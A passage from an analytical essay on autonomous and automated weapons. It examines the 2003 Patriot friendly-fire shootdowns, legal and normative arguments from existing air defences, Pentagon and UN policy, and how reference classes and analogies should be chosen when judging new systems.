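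Neither puts most of the blame on the operators. Hawley writes that the crews did what the Army had taught them to do. He quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and objected to giving such a lethal system to crews "trained to such a limited standard". Automation bias was certainly present, but Patriot crews were trained to trust the system, which doesn't quite fit the usual picture of operators coming to over-trust automation after a long run of easy cases.

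They differ more on the remedy. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator involvement and control, through new software, displays and training. Hawley recommended much the same in 2004 but was less hopeful by 2017. He argued that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment, and that it is often unreasonable to expect them to do this reliably. He wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Tornado shootdown supports his view, since the crew had time to decide and followed the computer's suggestion. He also blames the military's waterfall method of buying systems, as Ding does for Aegis.

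Hawley has a stake in this account, because it vindicates a warning that the Army ignored. He recalls a senior warrant officer on the investigating team telling him that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything" that happened to Patriot in Iraq. He claims only that specialists can predict the kinds of error an automated system will produce, not when or how often they will occur. The British board and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system, so this part of the explanation doesn't depend on his word.

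The Defense Science Board counted a third fratricide incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. A critic who uses the two shootdowns to argue for human judgment should include this incident, because the mistake was made by a person who wasn't using a Patriot.

### What the Army changed

The loss of the Hornet showed that putting launchers on standby was a poor way to get a second look at a target. The Army replaced this practice with Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, the launchers don't have to go to standby, but an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement, so an order to ready the launchers is no longer also an order to fire.

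The Army also rewrote much of Patriot's software and tested a larger battalion command post that would take over the decision to fire from the two people in the van. Hawley compares this post to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. That model is slightly uncomfortable, because the crew of one such cruiser, the Vincennes, mistakenly shot down an airliner in 1988, but the post would at least give the people deciding a wider view of the airspace.

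In 2006 the Army tried the new software and the command post in an operational test. Training for the test had gone badly, and simulated fratricides were still "all-too-frequent", as were the dropped and mismatched tracks that can lead to them. Hawley reports that the developers mostly ignored these problems when they asked for approval to release the software. According to Armed Forces Journal, the Pentagon's director of operational testing later concluded from another test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

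Britain's remedies were more modest. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and adding a cockpit warning to the Tornado for transponder failures. These changes address the particular fault that stopped the Tornado's transponder from responding, and they don't depend on anyone staying alert for 24 hours.

By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley thought was perhaps the most important change. Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's labels. But their courses were not much longer than before, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. The Air Force still had to approve any Patriot shot. In tests of new software, crews made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

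## Does existing practice make autonomy permissible?

The Patriot missile system stayed in service after 2003 and kept its automatic mode. At least 89 militaries operate air defences, and many of these weapons can fire without anyone approving the shot. An advocate may feel that such a common practice must be permissible, and that the acceptance premise therefore needs no further support.

But common use could show that automatic firing is lawful, or only that nobody objected to it. It could also have changed what officers, engineers and diplomats regard as appropriate, whatever the law says. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others, and even a lawful practice that most people regard as appropriate may be a bad one. For example, armies laid anti-personnel mines for generations while the practice was lawful and widely accepted.

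### What practice proves in law

Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that bind states even if they have signed no treaty on the subject. A customary rule needs both a general practice among states and a belief among them that the law requires or permits what they are doing. This belief, which lawyers call *opinio juris*, distinguishes a customary rule from a habit.

Denmark and the Netherlands argued before the International Court of Justice that West Germany had to accept a certain method of dividing the North Sea bed, partly because other states had drawn about 15 boundaries that way. In 1969 the court rejected this argument from practice because nothing showed that those states thought the law required them to use the method. It added that governments follow many ceremonial practices almost without fail, out of courtesy or tradition rather than any sense of legal duty.

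Navies likewise have a non-legal reason to let a gun fire by itself, which is to protect their ships, so the number of such guns is weak evidence of what governments believe the law allows. An open claim of a right to let machines choose and attack targets would be better evidence, but government statements can point the other way. Lord Astor, a British defence minister, told Parliament in 2014 that a human authorises every weapons release in British operations, even with Phalanx. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes this answer and also cites British military doctrine on the gun's automatic mode. Astor may have meant that someone authorises the gun by switching it on, but even then he was assuring Parliament that a human decides, not claiming a right to leave the decision to the gun.

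Arms makers can also be reluctant to acknowledge autonomous attacks. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator fully performs the drone's missions, although it had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" (Bode, 2025, *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*). A company can't speak for a state, but its denial gives little reason to think that everyone considers autonomous attacks lawful.

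Advocates have a better legal argument that doesn't rely on custom. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice observed that states make particular weapons unlawful by prohibiting them, so a weapon doesn't need prior authorisation. A navy may own a Phalanx because no rule forbids it. The navy may fire it if it follows the general law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm.

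The same rules apply to a drone that hunts vehicles in a town, but the facts differ, so a lawyer has to ask whether this drone can tell an armoured vehicle from an ambulance. A 1977 treaty that most states have joined requires them to review the legality of each new weapon. The United States hasn't joined, but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Such reviews would be pointless if a new weapon were legal just because an old one was.

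Other states' silence is even weaker evidence that the practice is permissible. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a failure to object can be evidence that states accept a practice as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Neither condition clearly holds here, because militaries keep their firing rules secret and a third country has little reason to protest when a ship shoots down a missile. Iran did sue the United States in 1989 over Flight 655, but it complained about the destruction of an airliner, not about an automatic setting that the crew hadn't used.

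### A catalogue of 28 air defences

Political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of automated air defence have narrowed what counts as human control over a weapon, without any government announcing or defending the change. Their study is mainly about what people come to regard as appropriate. Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns on armed drones, co-published it.

The catalogue covers 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated. The systems are of three types, date from the 1970s onwards, and come mainly from countries that lead in developing autonomous weapons. Twelve are American or Russian. Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which others had called unproblematic, were deliberately included, as were three systems that had shot down airliners.

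| Type | Systems | Examples | Reported automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in weapons | 11 | Phalanx, Goalkeeper, Crotale | Several respond in about six seconds |
| Area defences | 11 | Patriot, Iron Dome, S-400 | The S-400 responds in 9 to 10 seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once |
| Ballistic missile defences | 6 | Aegis (missile defence version), Arrow, THAAD | People involved in designing an Indian system say it may need a human only to abort an interception |

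Each entry covers a system's history, users, targets, upgrades and automated functions. Where possible, Bode and Watts added two rough indicators of a person's opportunity to intervene: the time from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, and the number of targets the system can handle at once. They drew on manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries, think tanks, news reports and existing databases.

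They then examined failures involving four of the systems: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, the Buk missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the Tor missiles that destroyed Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

Bode and Watts conclude that operators have gone from controlling these weapons to supervising them, which leaves them less to do but makes the job harder. An operator may have nothing useful to do for hours, then a few seconds to judge the output of a complicated machine. Bode and Watts call the resulting control "meaningless" in two senses: the operator can't really deliberate about the target, and control itself has come to mean less as upgrades have accumulated.

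In their view, a person in meaningful control has to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation outside, and be able to question the machine's choice. They want a treaty to require these conditions.

### Norms that nobody debated

Bode's later work explains how such a change could happen without anyone deciding on it. States make some norms in public, by arguing over texts at conferences, but other norms grow out of what engineers design, ministries buy and crews do every day. If a navy buys a gun that gives a human six seconds to supervise a shot, and other navies buy similar guns, the arrangement looks normal after 30 years, even though nobody declared that six seconds was enough.

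Governments have publicly committed themselves to human control or oversight of military AI, but they haven't agreed on how much control is enough. Bode argues that the weapons already in use set that standard. She extends the argument from air defences to loitering munitions, which at least 15 militaries have, and to software that helps commanders choose targets.

Campaigners provide perhaps the best evidence for this. In a 2012 report, Human Rights Watch described Phalanx and Iron Dome as precursors of fully autonomous weapons, and noted that people had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. By 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch helped found, was writing that the same systems "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". It pointed out that they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, attack munitions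 rather than people, and give a human the chance to override them.

An organisation set up to stop autonomous weapons had thus adopted a standard of control that an automatic gun could meet, much as Bode's theory would predict. But the campaigners may simply have examined the gun and found good reasons not to oppose it. They may also have known that no navy would give it up. Their points about surroundings and targets are sound, but their point about the override is weak because a person can do little in six seconds.

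### What the catalogue cannot show

A norm is a belief about what is proper, but the catalogue mostly records machines. To show that practice changed the norm, Bode and Watts would need evidence of what officers and officials thought before and after the weapons arrived, perhaps from training manuals, purchasing requirements and internal legal reviews. They would also have to rule out a common cause, such as faster missiles. Navies could have automated because missiles got faster, and people could have come to see automation as reasonable for the same reason, rather than because navies were already using it.

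The study's introduction states that automation "has already shaped" ideas of the operator's proper role, while its summary of the catalogue says automation "has arguably already shaped" them. The evidence supports only the version with "arguably". Bode's later claim that patterns of use "define the substance" of the norm is stronger than either.

Even the narrowing of human control is less certain than it sounds. Phalanx and similar weapons had highly automated tracking and targeting from early on, so humans had little control over them left to lose. At least one upgrade gave the operator more control. The makers of Crotale added an infrared camera that lets an operator see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

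Bode and Watts acknowledge that manufacturers may exaggerate, that militaries don't publish failed tests, and that a system with an automatic mode may seldom use it, so they ask readers to treat the entries as indicative. All of their case studies are disasters, and an operator who stops a mistaken shot rarely makes the news, so we can't tell from the study how often supervision works. The Vincennes is also an awkward example because its crew fired by hand while their computers had the correct altitude.

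A stronger design would compare navies that faced similar missiles but automated to different degrees, and ask their officers how much human control a weapon needs. If the officers with the most automated ships required the least human control, and hadn't chosen those ships because of that view, the causal claim would be much better supported.

The study is still useful as a warning about the acceptance premise. If it is right, people accept some of these weapons partly because they are used to them, so an advocate who cites that acceptance is relying partly on familiarity.

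### The case for the fast defences

The obvious reply is that states have accepted automatic defences with good reason, because they protect people from attacks too fast for anyone to handle by hand. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the U.S. Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that at today's speeds "there's no other answer" than to use AI. The nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003 are good evidence for this. A treaty banning such defences would also require governments to leave their own sailors and soldiers exposed, and governments that have these defences would refuse to join.

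Bode and Watts answer that the need for speed is something of a "self-fulfilling prophecy". That is a fair description of a long arms race, in which better defences encourage faster missiles, but it doesn't help a crew with a missile six seconds away. A Phalanx in automatic mode would apparently fail their proposed treaty conditions, because nobody can question the machine's choice of target in six seconds. They could count the crew's earlier decision to switch the gun on as human control, but they regard control at the moment of use as decisive. Without an exemption, their proposal would probably lose the navies' support, and the reply succeeds on this point.

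But it succeeds by giving a reason that doesn't extend to weapons that spend hours looking for targets. Even if states reject a ban, as predicted, the ban could still be right. The campaigners' 2020 paper also shows that many who want a treaty aren't trying to ban these defences.

### How the Pentagon contains the precedent

Under Directive 3000.09, most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised local defences, including older weapons like the Phalanx, provided that they select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. An advocate who cites the Phalanx therefore has to show that the new weapon meets the same conditions, which is roughly what the likeness premise requires.

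Exempt weapons still go through legal review and testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that a system must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. If a weapon can't keep to its commander's intentions and limits, it must end the engagement or get input from an operator before continuing.

The conditions are somewhat loose. An aircraft counts as equipment even when it has a pilot, as both jets that Patriot shot down did. The exemption has also grown, which is a small case of precedent creep in the rule that was meant to limit it. In 2012 it covered the defence of bases and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 version also covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and robotic vehicles, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Protecting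 a drone may be worthwhile, but nobody aboard will die if the weapon doesn't fire, so one of the best reasons for accepting Phalanx doesn't apply.

There is also little sign that the stricter route has had much effect. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the exempt and semi-autonomous categories were broad enough to cover every weapon proposed. Officials can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

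The directive is a policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a January memorandum on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement that weapons allow their operators to exercise enough human judgment about using force. According to CSIS, the June order that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive also requires a review every year after that. Annual reviews should keep the text current, but they will also make it easy to compare each version only with the previous one.

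Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, doubted that 90 days was enough time for analysis. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire against American troops, and warned that incidents could lead host countries to restrict U.S. bases or overflights. The 2023 text was apparently still in force after the deadline, since Wood and Hamilton were still discussing revision as a possibility in late September.

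Congress may limit the Pentagon's discretion over how it reviews autonomous weapons. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The main responsibility for testing would go to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

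The bill would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Bode and Watts had to rely on brochures and famous disasters, but a record of near misses could show how often operators catch a mistake in time.

### Old weapons at the UN

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2017 the UN's disarmament research institute said of air defences that the discussion had "not been about these sorts of existing, already long deployed systems" (quoted by Bode and Watts). The official subject of the convention's expert group is "emerging technologies", which made it easy to leave out older systems.

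Bode and Watts think this was a mistake, because the use of older weapons was setting a standard while the diplomats discussed future ones. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* points out that states have agreed in principle not to hand decisions about force to a machine "without any human control whatsoever". But almost any weapon with an off switch meets that requirement, so the question is how much control is enough. By 2025 the older systems had at least become an explicit issue, and a draft text allowed for excluding certain types.

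Two of the convention's 128 member states, the United States and Russia, kept its November 2026 review conference from opening treaty negotiations. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of armed conflict already governs these weapons. It had said in an earlier paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

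Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a binding protocol. Most participating governments thought the laws of war weren't designed for automated targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

So many governments are willing to discuss new law that an advocate can hardly claim nobody objects to autonomous weapons. Their wish for a treaty doesn't show that the weapons are already illegal, and may suggest the opposite, since states seldom work so hard to ban what they think the law already forbids. Russia's position doesn't amount to a general permission either. If existing law governs these weapons, each of them still has to comply with it, and the long use of the Phalanx doesn't show that a drone that can't recognise an ambulance is lawful.

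The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The drafters will have to settle how to treat the older defences. Listing conditions for an exemption, as the Pentagon does, is better than exempting weapons by name or age, which would invite manufacturers to describe their products as new versions of old ones. But the list needs to include the reason for the exemption, so that a later drafter who wants to add unmanned drones has to explain whose life the weapon is protecting.

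## When two systems belong in the same reference class

If old air defences are exempt, reviewers have to decide whether a new weapon is similar enough to be exempt too. They might compare it with the Phalanx, Patriot, or the last drone the army bought. The choice matters because each of these systems has a different record.

A reference class is the set of cases whose record people use to judge a new case. An insurer pricing a policy for a 22-year-old driver could use the accident rate of all drivers, of 22-year-olds, or of 22-year-olds who have never crashed. All three rates are correct and the customer belongs to all three groups, but each rate leads to a different premium.

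### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing a reference class in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, using invented statistics. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but he can't tell from them whether he should move to Madeira. Figures for English people with tuberculosis would help, but Smith also has an age, a trade and a family history, and each added detail leaves fewer people to count.

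Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases, recommended in 1949 using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This is decent advice, but it doesn't help Smith if he has only Venn's two figures, because neither class is narrower than the other. It also leaves open which details are worth narrowing by.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects the main definitions of probability, not only those based on counting, and that a probability is always relative to some description of the case. If so, the chance that a drone will hit the wrong vehicle can only be given relative to a description, such as the kind of drone, place and supervision involved. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point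 about medicine. A doctor who treats a patient's probability of recovery as a personal degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the patient should count.

The proposed drone that would search a town for armoured vehicles, for example, belongs to at least three classes.

| Class | Record | Verdict on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that can fire without approval | Dozens of militaries, about four decades, few famous disasters | Acceptable |
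| Automated weapons used where friendly forces are moving about | Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq hit friendly aircraft | Unacceptable |
| Drones whose trained model picks the target | A few reported attacks in Ukraine | Too early to tell |

An advocate will prefer the top row and a critic the middle one, and both can argue their case without saying anything false. The bottom row describes the technology best, but its few cases are hard to interpret. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes the maker of the ten drones that attacked near Bakhmut as saying that wherever the company sends them, "we know everything will be dead." If everything in the area is a target, the drones hardly need to tell one thing from another, so their success there is little evidence of how they would perform in a town.

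A reviewer who has chosen Patriot for comparison still has to decide what to count. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) measures the same two shootdowns in two ways. They made up 18 percent of the system's engagements, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. But the 60 batteries in the war had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so the rate per opportunity was tiny. A commander deciding how far to trust a Patriot that is about to fire needs the first figure, while the second is more useful to a pilot who has to fly past the batteries.

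Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who estimates many probabilities at once, because there are enough outcomes to correct the estimates. They also say these tools can't solve it for an individual case. A weapon that has fired 11 times in a war is much closer to an individual case.

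### What makes an analogy a good argument

The class that has the most in common with the new system may be the wrong one to choose. Some British court cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) show that judging by overall resemblance can go badly wrong. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, however, thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion of an analogy somewhat more probable.

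In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer owed her reasonable care partly because she had no chance to examine the drink beforehand. A court later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew its defects. Although a crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, the crane case fell outside the principle because it lacked the feature that explained the first ruling.

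The philosopher Mary Hesse set out three requirements for a good analogy in science. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected in the first case to the result being inferred in the second, and the second case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. The encyclopedia calls these requirements too strict. For example, Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. His guess was a good one even though he knew of no cause linking the 12 properties to the attraction.

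Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, keeps the core of Hesse's idea in a looser form. The shared features must be clearly connected to the result in the first case, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the second. For automation, this means the shared features must explain why the first system turned out well, and no known difference may undermine that explanation.

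Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not those things are similar. A program that moves money has no radar or gun barrels, but it could still resemble a Phalanx in how its mistakes arise and who can stop them.

A shared feature can count against the conclusion. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is colder than ancient Mars was, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so the analogy better supports life on ancient Mars. Similarly, a Phalanx gun and a fast drone swarm may both leave their operators only seconds to react. The short reaction time is a hazard that other features of the gun make up for, so sharing it doesn't help the case for the swarm.

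*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) discusses John Norton's view that each analogy depends on a local fact about the two cases, and that philosophers should stop looking for a universal scheme. Norton is probably right about universal schemes, but a reviewer still needs somewhere to start. Archaeologists and some biologists use lists of questions suited to their own field, and reviewers can do the same for automation.

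### Seven questions and the reasons for them

Scharre compares two weapons that could use the same seeker to find enemy radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has located. The Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours over an area where there might be one. If the seeker tended to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have far more time and space to find a wrong target. A good record with HARM would therefore be weak evidence about the Harpy, even if the electronics were identical.

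He divides risk into how likely a system is to fail and how much damage it could do before someone corrects it. An argument from precedent also depends on whether anyone would notice the failures, since otherwise the record is worthless. The seven questions below come from these three concerns. The five conditions for a ship's gun in the earlier chain of weapons were special cases of these questions, which also apply to machines that don't shoot.

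**Are the surroundings limited and known?** Engineers can test a machine only in situations they think of. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. The line was well known, but testing had missed its effect on the software. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Army Ranger's argument against autonomous weapons in close combat, accepts that they may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in "structured airspace", where there is little clutter. That is broadly sensible, but the Tornado was at almost 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, so a reviewer needs to ask what else is in the sky that day as well as what kind of place it is.

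Two systems are less comparable if the right action is clear for one and disputed for the other. When people can't agree on the right answer, engineers can't reliably build it in and testers can't score it. Nearly everyone agrees that a ship should destroy an incoming missile, but there is much less agreement about whether to attack a building with one enemy officer and an unknown number of families inside. Heather Roff told the Future of Life Institute that newer systems need to take on more tasks and vaguer ones, which makes this difference more important over time.

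Whether two systems belong in the same reference class depends partly on how quickly their mistakes do harm and whether anyone can undo it. If a thermostat malfunctions while its owner is away, the house gets cold and the owner can fix it, so people can safely learn about thermostats by using them. They can't safely learn about a weapon this way, because the harm may be irreversible and a fast weapon may repeat its mistake several times before anyone understands the first.

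**Does someone have a real chance to intervene?** Scharre says a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger "merely the illusion of control" at motorway speed in dense traffic. He also points out that the crews of today's supervised defensive weapons sit near them, communicate with them by cable, and can physically disable them. A remote operator depends on a radio link, so it matters whether the weapon stops or keeps attacking when the link fails.

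Deveraux (2026), in a U.S. Army War College monograph, objects to this emphasis. He argues that policy should define good human judgment across the whole engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after switching a weapon on. This fits the Phalanx well, because its crew makes the important decisions before switching it on. But those decisions rest on information that goes out of date. A crew's picture of nearby traffic is still accurate six seconds later, but may not be after a Harpy has circled for two hours.

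**Does an opponent gain by fooling the machine?** Enemies look for weaknesses in weapons, a problem that an autopilot flying through bad weather doesn't have. If a machine errs in one situation out of 10,000, an opponent who finds that situation can produce it every day. The average error rate from peacetime is then a poor guide to how often the machine will err against an opponent.

It matters whether copies of a system would fail separately. Two soldiers who see the same vehicle may judge it differently, and it is very unlikely that thousands would all make the same mistake in the same way. A thousand drones with a common flaw are more like one very large drone than a thousand soldiers, because identical software can make the same mistake in every drone.

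**Can people check the results?** A long record without known errors is reassuring only if someone would have found any errors. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require a standard document for each military AI system, listing its known failure modes, representative training data and appropriate uses. A reviewer could answer several of these seven questions from that document, provided someone other than the seller had checked it.

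### Six uses compared

In the table, a "yes" favours letting the machine act alone. The interceptor would orbit the Earth and attack missiles soon after launch, as in the Pentagon's plans for Golden Dome. The drone searches for vehicles and has no reliable link to its crew. The general-purpose model chooses targets and sends them to weapons unless a supervisor objects. The answers are judgments based on public information, and someone with test data might change several of them.

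| Question | Phalanx against missiles | Patriot against missiles | Patriot in mixed airspace | Space-based interceptor | Area-search drone | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, known surroundings? | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Clear right action? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Mistakes small or reversible? | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
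| Real chance to intervene? | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Little to gain by fooling it? | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Copies fail separately? | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Results easy to check? | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |

The Phalanx does best, though not perfectly. In February 1991, rounds from a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri. The usual account is that the gun was in an automatic mode and locked onto a cloud of decoy material the Missouri had released. The damage was slight, and the gun's short range and short bursts limit the harm such a mistake can do. These limits are also why the gun gets a "partly" for copies failing separately. All guns of one version may share a flaw, but each can hit only what is near its own ship.

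The two Patriot columns describe the same machine. A shot at a missile that doesn't exist wastes one interceptor if the sky is empty, but can kill a pilot if it is full of friendly jets. Both columns contain two "yes" answers, so a reviewer who simply added them up might conclude that the uses were about equally safe. The answers that change for the worse are the ones that explain the deaths in 2003. (Results are easier to check in mixed airspace because a missing jet is hard to overlook, whereas experts argued for years about how many Scuds Patriot had hit.)

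Michael, the Pentagon official, called an automated shot in space low-risk because it would only hit something that was attacking. The Patriot crews also thought they were firing at something that was attacking, so his reason holds only if the machine has identified its target correctly. Mistakes are possible even in space, which looks like a good setting for automation because it is mostly empty. An interceptor that attacks missiles as they climb would have to distinguish them from satellite launches and test flights, and destroying one of those by mistake could start a war. Nobody would be beside the interceptor to switch it off, and in Michael's scenario there are only 90 seconds to act.

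Missile warning satellites may be a better reference class for this weapon than ships' guns. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Scharre recounts that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. The comparison isn't exact, because an interceptor fired at a patch of sunlight would probably hit nothing, but the other side might see the shot as an attack. The Phalanx's record is therefore a weak reason to trust the interceptor, though this doesn't settle whether to build it, since it might stop a nuclear warhead that nothing else could.

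The area-search drone differs from the Phalanx on nearly every question. Its crew can judge only whether attacking armoured vehicles somewhere in the area is worth the risk to civilians, because nobody knows where the vehicles will be. Scharre notes that if a drone can return to base, as a single-use weapon can't, commanders might send it on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting, and so leave it to the machine whether to start the fighting.

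The old record gives the least support to the general-purpose model. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, say that software on a weapon needs a narrow, well-bounded function. They think it is not yet clear what large language models would add, and that using them would significantly increase the testing needed to prove that the weapon works. They also distinguish weapons from software that recommends targets to commanders. A model that only recommended targets would do better in two or three rows, as long as commanders had time to examine its suggestions and sometimes rejected them.

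A "no" in the table means that the advocate can't rely on the Phalanx as evidence on that point and needs direct evidence, such as trials with civilian vehicles on the roads. It doesn't show that a use is wrong.

### Every system is unique, and people pick what suits them

No two systems match in every respect. A strict enough reviewer could put each system in a class of its own, and then no system's record would count for or against any other. *The Specific Evidence Rule*, a paper on statistical evidence, argues that a class with one member is no longer general and so defeats the purpose of having a class.

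A difference found with the seven questions counts only if someone can explain how it makes harm more likely, larger or harder to notice. For a ship with a Phalanx, a crowded harbour counts but the ship's nationality doesn't. A critic therefore can't reject every precedent just by pointing out a difference, but an advocate has to respond when the critic gives such an explanation.

Explanations can be wrong, so they should also be tested by prediction. Researchers could describe a few dozen older systems using the seven questions, hide what happened to them, and ask people to predict which had serious accidents. If a question didn't improve the predictions, reviewers should drop it. Hawley's early work on Patriot is a small example of successful prediction, since it suggested that the automatic mode would cope badly with ordinary aircraft. But that is one case, recounted by Hawley himself,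 and nobody has yet properly tested the seven questions this way.

People will also choose whichever class suits them, perhaps without noticing. Medical researchers were similarly tempted to report whichever result of a drug trial looked best, so many journals now require them to register in advance what they will measure. Reviewers of an automated system could likewise write down the reference class and their reasons for choosing it before they look up that class's record.

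They should also report several classes. If all of them lead to the same conclusion, the choice of class doesn't matter much. If they don't, the differences between the classes suggest what to test. In the drone's case, the top two rows of the earlier table differ mainly in whether friendly forces or bystanders are around, so a trial on an empty range wouldn't test that difference.

These remedies only partly work for weapons, because everyone in the field already knows the famous accidents before choosing a class. It would help to have a testing office with no stake in the purchase choose the classes, or to make the advocate and a critic agree on them first.

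### The same test for critics

Critics also argue from old systems, usually from their accidents. Their reasoning has the same form as the advocate's, so it needs the same support. An accident in 1988 or 2003 is evidence about a modern AI system only if that system shares the features that explain the accident.

The Vincennes crew misreported correct data, likely because of stress and a poor display. The case is good evidence about what might happen if a navy gives officers an AI assistant that presents information badly during a fight, but poor evidence about a weapon that chooses its own targets, because no machine chose the target in this case.

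The Patriot shootdowns are more relevant. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses them to introduce the kinds of mistakes that newer military systems may make. Several features that help explain the shootdowns carry over to those systems: an army used the automation in conditions it wasn't suited to, operators had learned to trust the computer, and batteries with the same software could make the same error. A critic can reasonably expect these problems in any modern system whose operators have the same training and as little information.

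The classification errors carry over less well. Patriot mistook the Tornado for a missile because people had written very broad criteria. A trained model doesn't use such criteria, and it might have recognised the jet. It might also have failed in a way that Patriot couldn't. Scharre describes an experiment in which neural networks identified animals or objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence, in images that people saw as static or wavy lines. But those networks date from 2015, so a critic who cites them today has to show that current models share the weakness.

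Critics also need to say how people perform at the same task. CNA (2018), a U.S. research organisation, reports that fratricide caused 17 percent of American casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003. That figure can't be compared directly with Patriot's 18 percent, which is a share of engagements, but it does show that human control is no guarantee against killing one's own side. Ramos says much the same from experience. In Afghanistan in 2009, with radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointing to the same place, he authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He still wants a person to decide, and he may be right about close combat, but his own mistake doesn't support that view.

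In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges critics who object to autonomous weapons because they aren't human. Some of those critics say that machines could never obey the laws of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. That is a prediction about performance, so testing it requires comparing the machines' conduct with that of frightened, tired soldiers. Others say that killing is acceptable only if the person who decides to kill bears some risk and psychological burden. The seven questions aren't relevant to that objection, because it would apply even if the machine never made a mistake.

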